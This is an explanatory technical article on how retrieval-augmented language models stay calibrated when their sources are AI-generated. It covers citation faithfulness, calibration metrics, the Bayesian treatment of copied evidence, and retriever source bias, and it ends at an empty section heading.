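# Calibration of retrieval-augmented language models when their sources are machine-written

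## Retrieval, calibration and synthetic sources: the terms explained

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a system fetches documents and a language model writes the answer from them. ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews work this way, as do many systems that firms run over their own files. RAG makes up for the limits of parametric knowledge, the information a model acquires in training. This information stops at a certain date, leaves out private documents and contains errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its parameters lack.

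Until recently, people wrote nearly all the documents that a retrieval-augmented language model could fetch. But *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of sampled webpages contained AI-generated text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. A synthetic source is a document written wholly or largely by a language model, whether or not its content is true. Such sources matter for calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Few readers check every document behind an answer, so many have little besides the stated confidence to judge it by.

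### One question, step by step

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "Who plays Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight?" Their corpus, the whole set of documents the system could search, consisted of 40,791 Wikipedia passages of roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) each.

The system first turns the question into a query, the text it searches with. A simple system uses the question itself, but many systems have a model rewrite or expand it. In HyDE, a technique that Tang and colleagues cover, the model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches for documents that resemble it. Machine-written text can therefore influence the search before the system retrieves any documents.

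The retriever, the component that scores and ranks documents, then compares the query with the passages. Khan and Bhuyan used BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the exact terms it shares with the query. A dense retriever instead turns the query and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and scores each pair by the inner product, so a passage can match the query in meaning without sharing its words. Many systems run both and merge the rankings because the two methods make different errors. All these scores measure how closely a passage resembles the query, not whether it is true or useful. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that the top-ranked document often led to a wrong answer when a lower-ranked document could have led to a better one.

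The system keeps a few documents from the ranked list, sometimes after a second model has reordered it, and gives their text to the language model. This text is called the context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical assembly step, in which the system removes duplicates, tries to cover different aspects of the query and prefers recent or domain-relevant sources. In the Joker case, the context held five passages, including part of the article on the actor Heath Ledger and a plot summary of a Batman television episode.

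Khan and Bhuyan prompted the model to answer only from the passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The model wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited the Ledger article. Khan and Bhuyan did not ask how sure the model was, but a system can add that question as a last step. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, for example, Kim and Kang (2026) ask their models for a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is correct.

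Newer systems run these steps in a loop that the model controls. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model using the company's web search tool can choose whether to search, and a reasoning model can refine its searches as it reads the results. A misleading page can then affect both the model's later searches and its answer.

### Where a source gains or loses influence

A source passes through this chain only if the retriever selects it, the model relies on it, and the model cites it. Selection excludes the most sources. In the Joker case, the retriever selected five of 40,791 passages, and the others could not affect the answer.

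Reliance is harder to observe. Models use long contexts poorly and tend to overlook material in the middle. Tang and colleagues note that a test that scores only the final answer cannot show whether the model ignored the evidence or the retriever never found it. A right answer does not prove that the model used any passage either, since it may have answered from parametric knowledge, which very likely includes facts such as the lead villain of a famous film.

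*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the answer depended on the document. When asked for the capital of Germany, a model can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite any document that agrees, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful.

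Khan and Bhuyan tested for this by copying four words of the model's own answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of the television plot summary and running the question again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context. The citation followed the planted words in about 14% and 15% of cases on two question sets built on Wikipedia, in 9% on a third Wikipedia set, and in 3% on a set drawn from the web. Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. A narrower reading seems safer, because the test measures how often planted words can change a citation, not how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. The model is also far smaller than those behind current commercial products.

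Conversely, a page can contribute to an answer without being cited. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025 and found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three to four. Those models are now old, but OpenAI still notes in its documentation that a model often consults more sources than it cites.

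A longer list of citations does not mean that each one contributed much to the answer. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, counted an average of 6.9 citations per prompt for ChatGPT, 12.1 for Google and 16.4 for Perplexity. They then scored how strongly each cited page was reflected in the answer, from 0 to 1. ChatGPT's pages averaged 0.27, against about 0.06 for the other two systems. The score rests largely on shared wording and on how early and how often the answer refers to the page, so a page that happens to agree with the answer can also score high. Zhang, He and Yao are independent researchers who write about search optimisation, and their numbers are best taken as a rough indication. Even so, an audit of the pages a system cites can produce different results from an audit of the pages it read.

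### What calibration means, and where the confidence comes from

A system is well calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, for every confidence level *c*:

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Jang and colleagues use a variant in which the decision a user makes after reading the answer must be right. This is closer to what matters in practice but harder to measure. They used a second model in place of the user.

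The definition does not specify where the number comes from. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes the main options: token probabilities, a number the model states, agreement across repeated samples, and hedging words.

Token probabilities are the values a model internally assigns to every possible next token at each step. Researchers combine the values for the tokens in the answer. Kim and Kang take their geometric mean so that long answers do not score low merely because of their length. For multiple-choice questions, *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) computes the probability of each option and rescales the values to sum to one. Many closed models do not expose these probabilities.

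Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text, across five open models and four sets of questions. The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. They did not test retrieved documents, but these also come before the answer, so a rise in token probability after retrieval does not necessarily mean that the model has better grounds for its answer.

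Any model can be asked to state its confidence as a number. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in models tuned on human feedback, this number can be better calibrated than raw token probabilities, which may lose calibration during the tuning. The number also changes with the wording of the request, and prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers and asked only for a probability, the models barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

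Measuring agreement requires running the same question several times. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) usually has the model answer four times, takes the most frequent answer, and averages the confidence stated in the runs that gave it. Simpler versions use the share of runs that agree as the confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistent answers can still be wrong, and describes a proposal to compare different models instead, since they often make different errors. In RAG, if every run reads the same context, one false page can produce the same wrong answer each time.

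Hedging words such as "probably" must be converted into numbers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a second model to estimate from the sentence, on a scale of 0 to 100, how probable the writer considers the statement. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) argues that a single number does not capture how subjective such phrases are, since one reader may take a phrase to mean near certainty and another may take it to mean a good chance.

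Stated confidence includes both numerical estimates and hedging, since either can appear in the answer. Readers don't see token probabilities or agreement unless a developer displays them.

### Scoring confidence: ECE and the Brier score

The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

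$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n_b* the number in bin *b*, acc_b the share of them that are right, and conf_b their average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability *p_i* given for each answer and the outcome *y_i*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

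$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, and all of it comes from the answers given at 90%. For the Brier score, each of the 45 right answers at 90% contributes 0.1² = 0.01, and each of the 15 wrong ones contributes 0.9² = 0.81. At 60%, each of the 24 right answers contributes 0.16, and each of the 16 wrong ones contributes 0.36. The total is 0.45 + 12.15 + 3.84 + 5.76 = 22.2, and dividing by 100 gives 0.222. This is only a little better than the 0.25 a system would get by assigning 50% to every answer.

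A system can be well calibrated and still get most answers wrong. If it assigns 30% confidence to each of its answers to 100 hard questions and gets 30 right, its ECE is zero. A well-calibrated system's confidence can also be uninformative. The system in the table got 69 answers right. If it had assigned 69% confidence to every answer, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.214, both better than its actual scores, but readers could not have used the confidence to tell which answers to doubt.

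Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. A system that assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, and 85% to answers that are right 40% of the time, ranks its answers usefully but is overconfident at both levels. Kim and Kang found this pattern in token probabilities read after the prompt that had produced the answers. These probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.702 for the models' stated confidence, but their mean exceeded accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

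ECE has weaknesses. Accuracy estimates are unreliable in bins with few answers, so Ozaki and colleagues prefer adaptive calibration error, which draws the bins so that each holds about the same number of answers. Opposite errors within a bin also cancel out. Suppose a system reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time when its sources are human-written and 70% of the time when they are synthetic. If each kind of source accounts for half the answers, the ECE is zero, and the problem shows up only when the two groups are scored separately.

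### The kinds of synthetic source

Many experiments use rewrites, in which a model rewords a page that a person wrote. Rewrites let researchers change the wording while keeping the meaning fixed. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) warns that they may not capture the full variety of naturally occurring AI text, so it adds a collection of 24,300 user questions with 58,500 human answers and 26,900 answers that ChatGPT wrote itself.

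An article can also begin as an answer that a model gives from parametric knowledge. Someone has the model expand the answer into a full page, and the page goes online. If the same model later retrieves that page, it is a self-authored source, which looks like outside evidence but contains little or nothing that was not already in the model. Some developers build a similar loop on purpose. Tang and colleagues describe one system that retrieves from its own past outputs and another that reads retrieved documents together with documents a model has just written.

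Fabricated content, such as an invented study or an event that never took place, has no basis in any source. A person may ask a model for it in order to deceive, but models also produce it when no one intends them to.

Mixed text is the hardest to classify. The test sets in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) include human openings continued by a model, documents that alternate human and machine sentences, human drafts polished by a model, and machine text that people have edited to read more naturally. *LLMTrace* (2025) adds another kind by masking sentences in a human text and having a model fill the gaps. The figure of nearly 25% for the web counts pages that contain AI-generated text, so it includes mixed pages as well as wholly synthetic ones.

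Of these labels, only "fabricated" implies that a page is false. A faithful rewrite of an accurate page is accurate, and people often made errors and copied each other long before language models existed. For calibration, it matters more whether a synthetic source is wrong or merely repeats another source. False pages lower accuracy, while repetition can raise confidence without adding evidence, since five pages that restate one original provide little more evidence than the original alone.

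The table's 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 were right, could have come about in either way. False pages may have turned nine answers wrong when the system would otherwise have got 54 right, as its confidence implied. Or the system could never have got more than 45 right, and repetition of the same claim across several pages raised its stated confidence from 75% to 90%. The ECE and the Brier score are identical in the two cases. Removing the false pages would close the gap in the first case. In the second, the system would have to detect that several pages amount to one source, and a duplicate filter that compares wording may well miss this, because a rewrite changes the wording and keeps the claim.

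## What probability theory says about copied evidence

A reviewer tests a new gadget and publishes the result. A model summarises the review, a second website turns the summary into a buying guide, and a third website rewrites the guide. Kumari uses this example in *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* to show how an AI system can find several pages that agree but all derive from one test. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) treats sources as independent if they rest on separately gathered evidence, such as different interviews, measurements or datasets, regardless of how many outlets are listed.

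### Five pages that agree

Take a yes-or-no claim that is as likely to be true as false before anyone looks at the sources, and suppose that each source is right 70% of the time. A source is then 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds, here 1 to 1, by this ratio once for each independent source. For *k* independent pages that all support the claim:

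$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{k}$$

Starting from even odds, five independent pages that each support a claim with a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 give odds of about 69 to 1, or 98.6% confidence. If all five descend from one draft, the other four pages would repeat the draft whether it was right or wrong. The ratio then counts only once, and the justified confidence is 70%.

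A system seldom knows whether its pages are independent or copied from one draft. Suppose there is a 50% chance, before anyone reads the pages, that they share a draft. If the claim is true, a single draft supports it with probability 0.7, and five independent pages all support it with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168, for an average of 0.434. If the claim is false, the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.002, for an average of 0.151. The odds that the claim is true are therefore 0.434 to 0.151, or about 74% confidence. This is lower than 84%, the average of 98.6% for independent pages and 70% for copies, because copies always agree and independent pages often do not. The agreement is therefore evidence of copying, and it raises the chance that the pages share a draft from 50% to 85%. Even a 10% initial chance of a common draft lowers the justified confidence from 98.6% to 87%.

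Now let two independent pages by human authors contradict the five. Each divides the odds by 7/3.

| How the five pages arose | Confidence from the five alone | After two independent pages disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 98.6% | 92.7% |
| 50% chance of one draft | 74% | 35% |
| From one draft | 70% | 30% |

A system that counts pages would treat this as five sources against two and assign the claim 92.7% confidence. If the five pages all come from one source, the count is one against two, and the claim is probably false.

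These figures are the confidence the pages justify, which may differ from the confidence a model states. Models can miscount copied evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) describes an experiment in which two small models accepted far more false claims after three identical reprints than after one report.

### What independence requires

Philosophers worked on this problem long before language models existed, usually with witnesses in place of web pages. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it highly probable. A false witness could have told any of a great many other stories, so a match between false ones would be a remarkable coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* states the independence that such arguments need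 as a formal condition. If *A* is the claim and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are two reports of it, then

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) = P(E_2 \mid A) \quad\text{and}\quad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid \neg A)$$

Two reports are conditionally independent if someone who already knew whether the claim was true would learn nothing about the second report from seeing the first. Copies don't meet this condition, because a mistake in the first report makes the same mistake in the second almost certain.

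Lewis's point about the number of possible stories implies that counting copies as independent sources inflates confidence more on open questions than on yes-or-no ones. Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers, and sources that err spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong ones. If one page is right 70% of the time, confidence in its answer should be 70%. If two such pages agree independently, confidence should rise to 98%, compared with 84.5% for a yes-or-no question. If one page is a copy of the other, it should stay at 70%. The 98% figure assumes that errors scatter, but pages written by one model may well share the same wrong answer.

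Agreement also raises confidence only if the individual reports have some credibility. Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that enough agreement among independent witnesses could establish a story even if no single report had any credibility. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that it cannot do so under the condition above. In the five-page example, sources that are right half the time have a ratio of 0.5/0.5 = 1, and five of them leave the confidence at 50%.

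Pages can be statistically dependent even if none copied another. Voters who share evidence, concepts or methods tend to be right together and wrong together, even when they vote in secret and don't influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it as a common mistake to assume that such votes are independent. The same reasoning applies to articles that one model writes for five unconnected websites. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that three AI agents that share a model family or a corpus may provide much less than three agents' worth of independent information.

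### Between a copy and an independent source

Most rewritten pages lie somewhere between these extremes. One may keep a detail that another drops, or correct a slip. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, *k* sources whose errors have correlation *ρ* are worth this many independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.3, five sources provide as much evidence as about 2.3 independent ones, and adding more sources can never raise that equivalent number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

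Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out the equivalent for yes-or-no claims. In their model, a source issues three reports, each right 65% of the time, and a dependence parameter sets how strongly the reports tend to be right or wrong together. If all three agree, they are worth 3 independent reports at a dependence of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 at full dependence. With even prior odds, these values justify confidence of about 86%, 74%, 69% and 65%, so agreement loses most of its value well before the reports become exact copies.

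Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested the arithmetic on text. He wrote memos about fictional companies and had a small language model read each one repeatedly and estimate the company's revenue. He then combined the estimates using two formulas, one that treated them as independent and one that allowed for their common source. After one reading, the first formula's 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time. After 32 readings of the same memo, they contained it only 26% of the time, because the intervals shrank although the evidence had not grown. The second formula's intervals contained it between 85% and 94% of the time. When Bara used 16 readings of 16 memos that each rested on separate evidence, both formulas' intervals contained the true revenue 92.7% of the time.

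The model also tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo, with a correlation of about 0.72 between the errors. Its mistakes do not seem to have carried over much from one memo to another, since the first formula did not fail on the 16 separate memos. But the task was simple arithmetic about invented firms. A model's misconception about a real subject could recur in everything it writes on that subject, whatever sources it uses.

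### When agreement reflects real consensus

Pages also agree because a claim is true and many people have checked it. A system that treated all agreement as copying would be underconfident about settled facts. It would assign 70% to a claim when five independent pages justify 98.6%. Shao and colleagues found this problem in practice. When reports were independent, an instruction to count each source once moved two models that followed it almost perfectly further from the correct probability.

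The philosophical version of this dispute concerns experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a listener who knows the arrangement should give the followers no extra weight. In Goldman's Bayesian argument, a second believer matters only through the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{second believes} \mid \text{first believes, claim true})}{P(\text{second believes} \mid \text{first believes, claim false})}$$

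For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not move.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the general principle Goldman draws from such cases is false, and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. He offers a qualified defence of "going by the numbers". Dependent sources can add evidence through selection. Suppose four websites each check a draft before republishing it, and each would publish 90% of true drafts and 80% of false ones. If their checks are independent, each republication multiplies the odds that the draft is true by 0.9/0.8, and confidence in it rises from 70% to 79%, still far below 98.6%. This calculation assumes that no other sites saw the draft. If many others saw it and declined to publish it, those rejections are evidence against the claim, but a search system misses them because it retrieves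 only published articles.

If a single draft accurately summarises five independent studies that agree, and each study is right 70% of the time, the draft alone deserves 98.6% confidence, but further copies of it still add nothing. Bara proves that reports derived only from one body of evidence cannot together contain more information about the question than that evidence does. A model that rewrites a page can exceed this limit only by adding information from elsewhere, such as a correction from its parametric knowledge.

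Real consensus and copying can look identical. Bara shows that no rule based only on the reports can be right in both cases. If two agreeing reports are each right 70% of the time, the correct answer is 70% if one copied the other and 84.5% if they are independent, so any fixed answer is at least 7 percentage points off in one of the two cases. Records of where each report came from would help, but they cannot rule out a hidden common cause. Wording is a poor substitute for them. Metales and colleagues built a detector that linked 92% of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but it linked none of the rewrites by three language models, which produced 200 each.

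A system that cannot trace its sources can still use the base rate of copying. The 74% in the table is right on average if half of such sets of pages share a draft. The base rate was well above zero before language models. Metales and colleagues found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. If easier rewriting raises the rate, confidence levels that used to be right will be too high. For example, a system tuned to a corpus in which one set in ten shared a draft would assign 87% to a claim on which five pages agree. If the share rises to one in two, that is 13 points too high.

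### When the mix of sources changes

Calibration can also fail without any copying, simply because one kind of source is more accurate than the other. Suppose that, among answers given at confidence *c*, those that rest on human sources are right at rate *a_h* and those that rest on synthetic sources at rate *a_s*. If *s* is the synthetic share of these answers, then

$$\text{accuracy at } c = (1-s)\,a_h + s\,a_s$$

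Let *a_h* be 0.85 and *a_s* be 0.65. At a synthetic share of 25%, accuracy is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.80, so a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated. At a share of 75%, accuracy falls to 0.70, and the same 80% is 10 points too high. The model has not changed, and neither have the two accuracy rates. For a system that was calibrated at share *s*₀, subtracting the new accuracy from the old gives the error:

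$$c - \text{accuracy} = (s - s_0)(a_h - a_s)$$

Whether a larger share of synthetic sources makes a system overconfident or underconfident depends on which sources are more accurate. If answers from human sources are right 75% of the time and answers from synthetic sources 95%, a system that reports 80% confidence is calibrated when 25% of its answers come from synthetic sources. At a 75% share, accuracy rises to 90%, so a system still reporting 80% is underconfident by 10 points. If the two accuracy rates are equal, the mix makes no difference. More synthetic text therefore does not imply overconfidence unless it also leads to more wrong answers, and whether it does has to be measured.

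The formula assumes that the model gives the same confidence whichever kind of source it used. A model that assigned 85% to the first group and 65% to the second would stay calibrated at any mix. The formula also holds *a_h* and *a_s* fixed, although human authors may start to repeat synthetic errors, and it sorts each answer into one group, although many answers draw on both kinds of page.

Here *s* is the share of answers at a given confidence level that rest on synthetic sources, not the share of synthetic pages on the web or in the corpus. Repetition among the sources can raise *s*. If a quarter of all answers rest on synthetic sources, but those answers reach 90% confidence twice as often as the others because their sources repeat each other, then *s* at 90% confidence is 40%.

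### Calibration under distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift when the data a system meets in use differ from the data its developers tuned or tested it on. In the standard early result, Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under shift even where the system keeps part of its accuracy. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites this result and a later finding that accuracy estimates based on a model's confidence also become less reliable under natural shifts.

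*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older and newer image classifiers on artificially corrupted pictures. The older ones lost calibration as expected, but the calibration of the newer ones stayed largely stable. The newer ones had typically been underconfident on ordinary pictures, so a move towards overconfidence brought some of them closer to the correct level. A shift in the data can also cause underconfidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, gives a worked example in which a change in how common positive cases are leaves accuracy consistently above the stated probability.

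Calibration in language models also carries over only partly to new kinds of data. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence more accurately on mathematics problems, then tested them on general-knowledge and science questions. Calibration improved there too, but clear errors remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tuned its method on some languages and tested it on others. The method had an average ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities, but the change of language removed its usual mathematical guarantee. None of these studies varied the synthetic share of a corpus, so they make the mechanism credible but cannot supply the values of *a_h*, *a_s* or *s*.

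Developers can often restore calibration by collecting new answers, checking them and adjusting the model's confidence to match. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a result in which 50 labelled examples from the new data recovered most of the lost calibration. In the mixture example, recalibration would lower 80% to 70%, and developers would have to repeat it whenever the share changed again. Recalibration also depends on confidence still separating right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that on much harder biomedical questions the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance. Recalibration could then do little more than assign every answer the same average confidence.

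## Experiments on search: which documents reach the model

Search largely determines *s*, the share of answers that rest on synthetic sources. If a retriever ranks machine-written pages above human-written pages with the same content, *s* can exceed the synthetic share of the corpus. Researchers call this tendency source bias. They have measured it many times since 2023, but they disagree about its cause and how general it is.

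### How a retriever scores a page

BM25 scores a page by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight than common ones. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and BM25 also lowers the scores of long pages.

The neural retrievers in these experiments are dense retrievers, which compare vectors called embeddings. The encoders that produce the embeddings are language models, typically small ones such as Google's BERT. Each embedding holds several hundred numbers, and the relevance score *s(q,d)* is the inner product of the embeddings of the query *q* and the page *d*. The system computes the page embeddings in advance, so for each search it only has to compute the query's embedding.

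BM25 is a fixed formula, but a neural retriever learns which embeddings to produce. In contrastive training, developers supply queries, each with a passage that people have marked as relevant (a positive) and others treated as irrelevant (negatives). Training adjusts the encoders until positives score higher than negatives. If a trait such as smooth prose is more common among the positives, the retriever may learn to give passages with that trait higher scores, whatever the query.

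### Human pages and their machine-written twins

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "source bias". The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite every document in two collections of human text, 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers (SciFact) and 109,739 Wikipedia passages (NQ320K). The retrievers then searched the human and machine-written versions together. To check that the rewrites kept the meaning, the researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was machine-written. They judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in 100% of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs.

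The main measure compares how often a relevant human text came first in the ranking with how often a relevant machine text did. For the neural retriever ANCE on the scientific abstracts, the figures were 15.3% and 24.7% of queries. Dai and colleagues express the difference as a percentage of the average of the two:

$$\text{Relative } \Delta = \frac{15.3 - 24.7}{\tfrac{1}{2}(15.3 + 24.7)} \times 100 = -47$$

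The scale runs from −200, where only machine text ever comes first, to +200, where only human text does. All four neural retrievers favored machine text, scoring between −26 and −47 on the abstracts and between −7 and −52 on Wikipedia. BM25 favored human text, scoring +24 and +17. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is because people also wrote the queries, in wording closer to the human pages. BM25 no longer favored human text on the abstracts when ChatGPT wrote the twins, while the neural retrievers still scored between −22 and −33.

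The bias is smaller when measured over more of the ranking. Over the top five results, ANCE's bias shrinks from −47 to −14, probably because the human twin often ranks only a little lower. A system that passes five pages to the model may therefore include both twins, repeating the same evidence.

Starting with a keyword search does not prevent source bias if a neural model then reorders the results. When the re-ranker monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 abstracts, the score went from +24 to −67.

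### The low-perplexity explanation

Dai and colleagues noticed that the rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. For a text of *S* words or word pieces, its logarithm is

$$\log \text{PPL}(d) = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\log P(w_i \mid \text{context})$$

Language models write by choosing probable words, so their text tends to be easy for other language models to predict. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, argued that neural retrievers treat this predictability as a sign of relevance. They had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, and ANCE, a neural retriever, gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity, a measure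 of how unpredictable text is, and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets.

They also offered a theoretical reason. BERT learns to predict hidden words before anyone trains it to retrieve documents. Under three simplifying assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that the gradients of the two tasks (the directions in which training pushes a page's embedding *d*) always agree in sign:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{retrieval}}}{\partial d} = K \odot \frac{\partial L_{\text{language}}}{\partial d}, \qquad K > 0$$

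Each *L* is a training loss, and *K* multiplies each entry of the gradient by a positive number. A change that makes a page easier to predict should therefore also raise its relevance score. The theory implies that retrievers built on better language models will find relevant pages more accurately but also have stronger source bias.

Changing the temperature can slightly change a text's meaning, so the team also estimated the effect of perplexity with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a page's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it. The second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. The estimated effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate would be the same if some other trait of machine text had caused the gap in scores between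 human and machine pages. Authorship has only two values here, so the estimate is the gap in scores divided by the gap in perplexity.

Wang and colleagues turned the estimate into a correction. If *β* is the estimated effect of perplexity *P* on the score, the corrected score is

$$\tilde{s}(q,d) = s(q,d) - \beta P(d)$$

Since *β* is usually negative, the correction adds most to pages that are hard to predict, whoever wrote them. It needs only 128 example pairs and no retraining. On general web queries, measured over the top three results, it moved a BERT retriever's bias from −24 to +6. But it moved ANCE's from −21 to +35, leaving ANCE more biased towards human text than it was towards machine text before the correction. On biomedical queries, all six retrievers still ranked machine text higher after the correction. Most losses in ranking quality were under 2 points on a 100-point scale,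 but the BERT retriever lost nearly 8 on the biomedical queries.

### The training explanation

All four neural retrievers in the original test had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, suspected that this training, not the underlying language model, caused the bias toward machine text. If low perplexity alone caused it, a retriever built on BERT should rank machine text higher even before any training on relevance labels. If the labels cause it, the bias should appear with that training and vary with the training data.

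Xion and Nejdl used the same twins and the same scale to test four retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO. Before that training, the retrievers had learned only from text without human relevance labels.

| Retriever | Abstracts, before | Abstracts, after | Wikipedia, before | Wikipedia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
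| AugTriever, TQGen+ | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever, All | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before training on MS MARCO, four of the eight scores favoured human text and four favoured machine text. Afterwards, seven favoured machine text. Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, but that is too strong, because three of the eight scores moved towards human text. Some of the largest scores are also based on few cases. After training, the first AugTriever model retrieved abstracts so badly that it ranked a human text first for only about 9 of 300 queries and a machine text first for about 20, which gives its score of −75.9.

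When Xion and Nejdl trained the same four retrievers on human Wikipedia passages, all of them ranked human text higher on the Wikipedia test, with scores from +33 to +96. When they trained on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages, Contriever's score fell from +96 to −50, meaning it now ranked machine text higher. Retrievers could therefore become more biased toward machine text as it enters their training data. Training on the human scientific abstracts had no consistent effect on which kind of text the retrievers favored.

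Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation by measuring the perplexity of both twins with the retriever's own encoder and checking whether the more predictable twin received the higher relevance score. It did about half the time, roughly what chance would give, and only 42% of the time for Contriever on the abstracts. The measurements may be rough, because they attached BERT's original word-predicting layer to an encoder that later training had altered. But the proof by Wang and colleagues assumes that this layer still fits the encoder. If the fit is poor, the measurements are unreliable and the proof does not apply either.

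### What the labels teach

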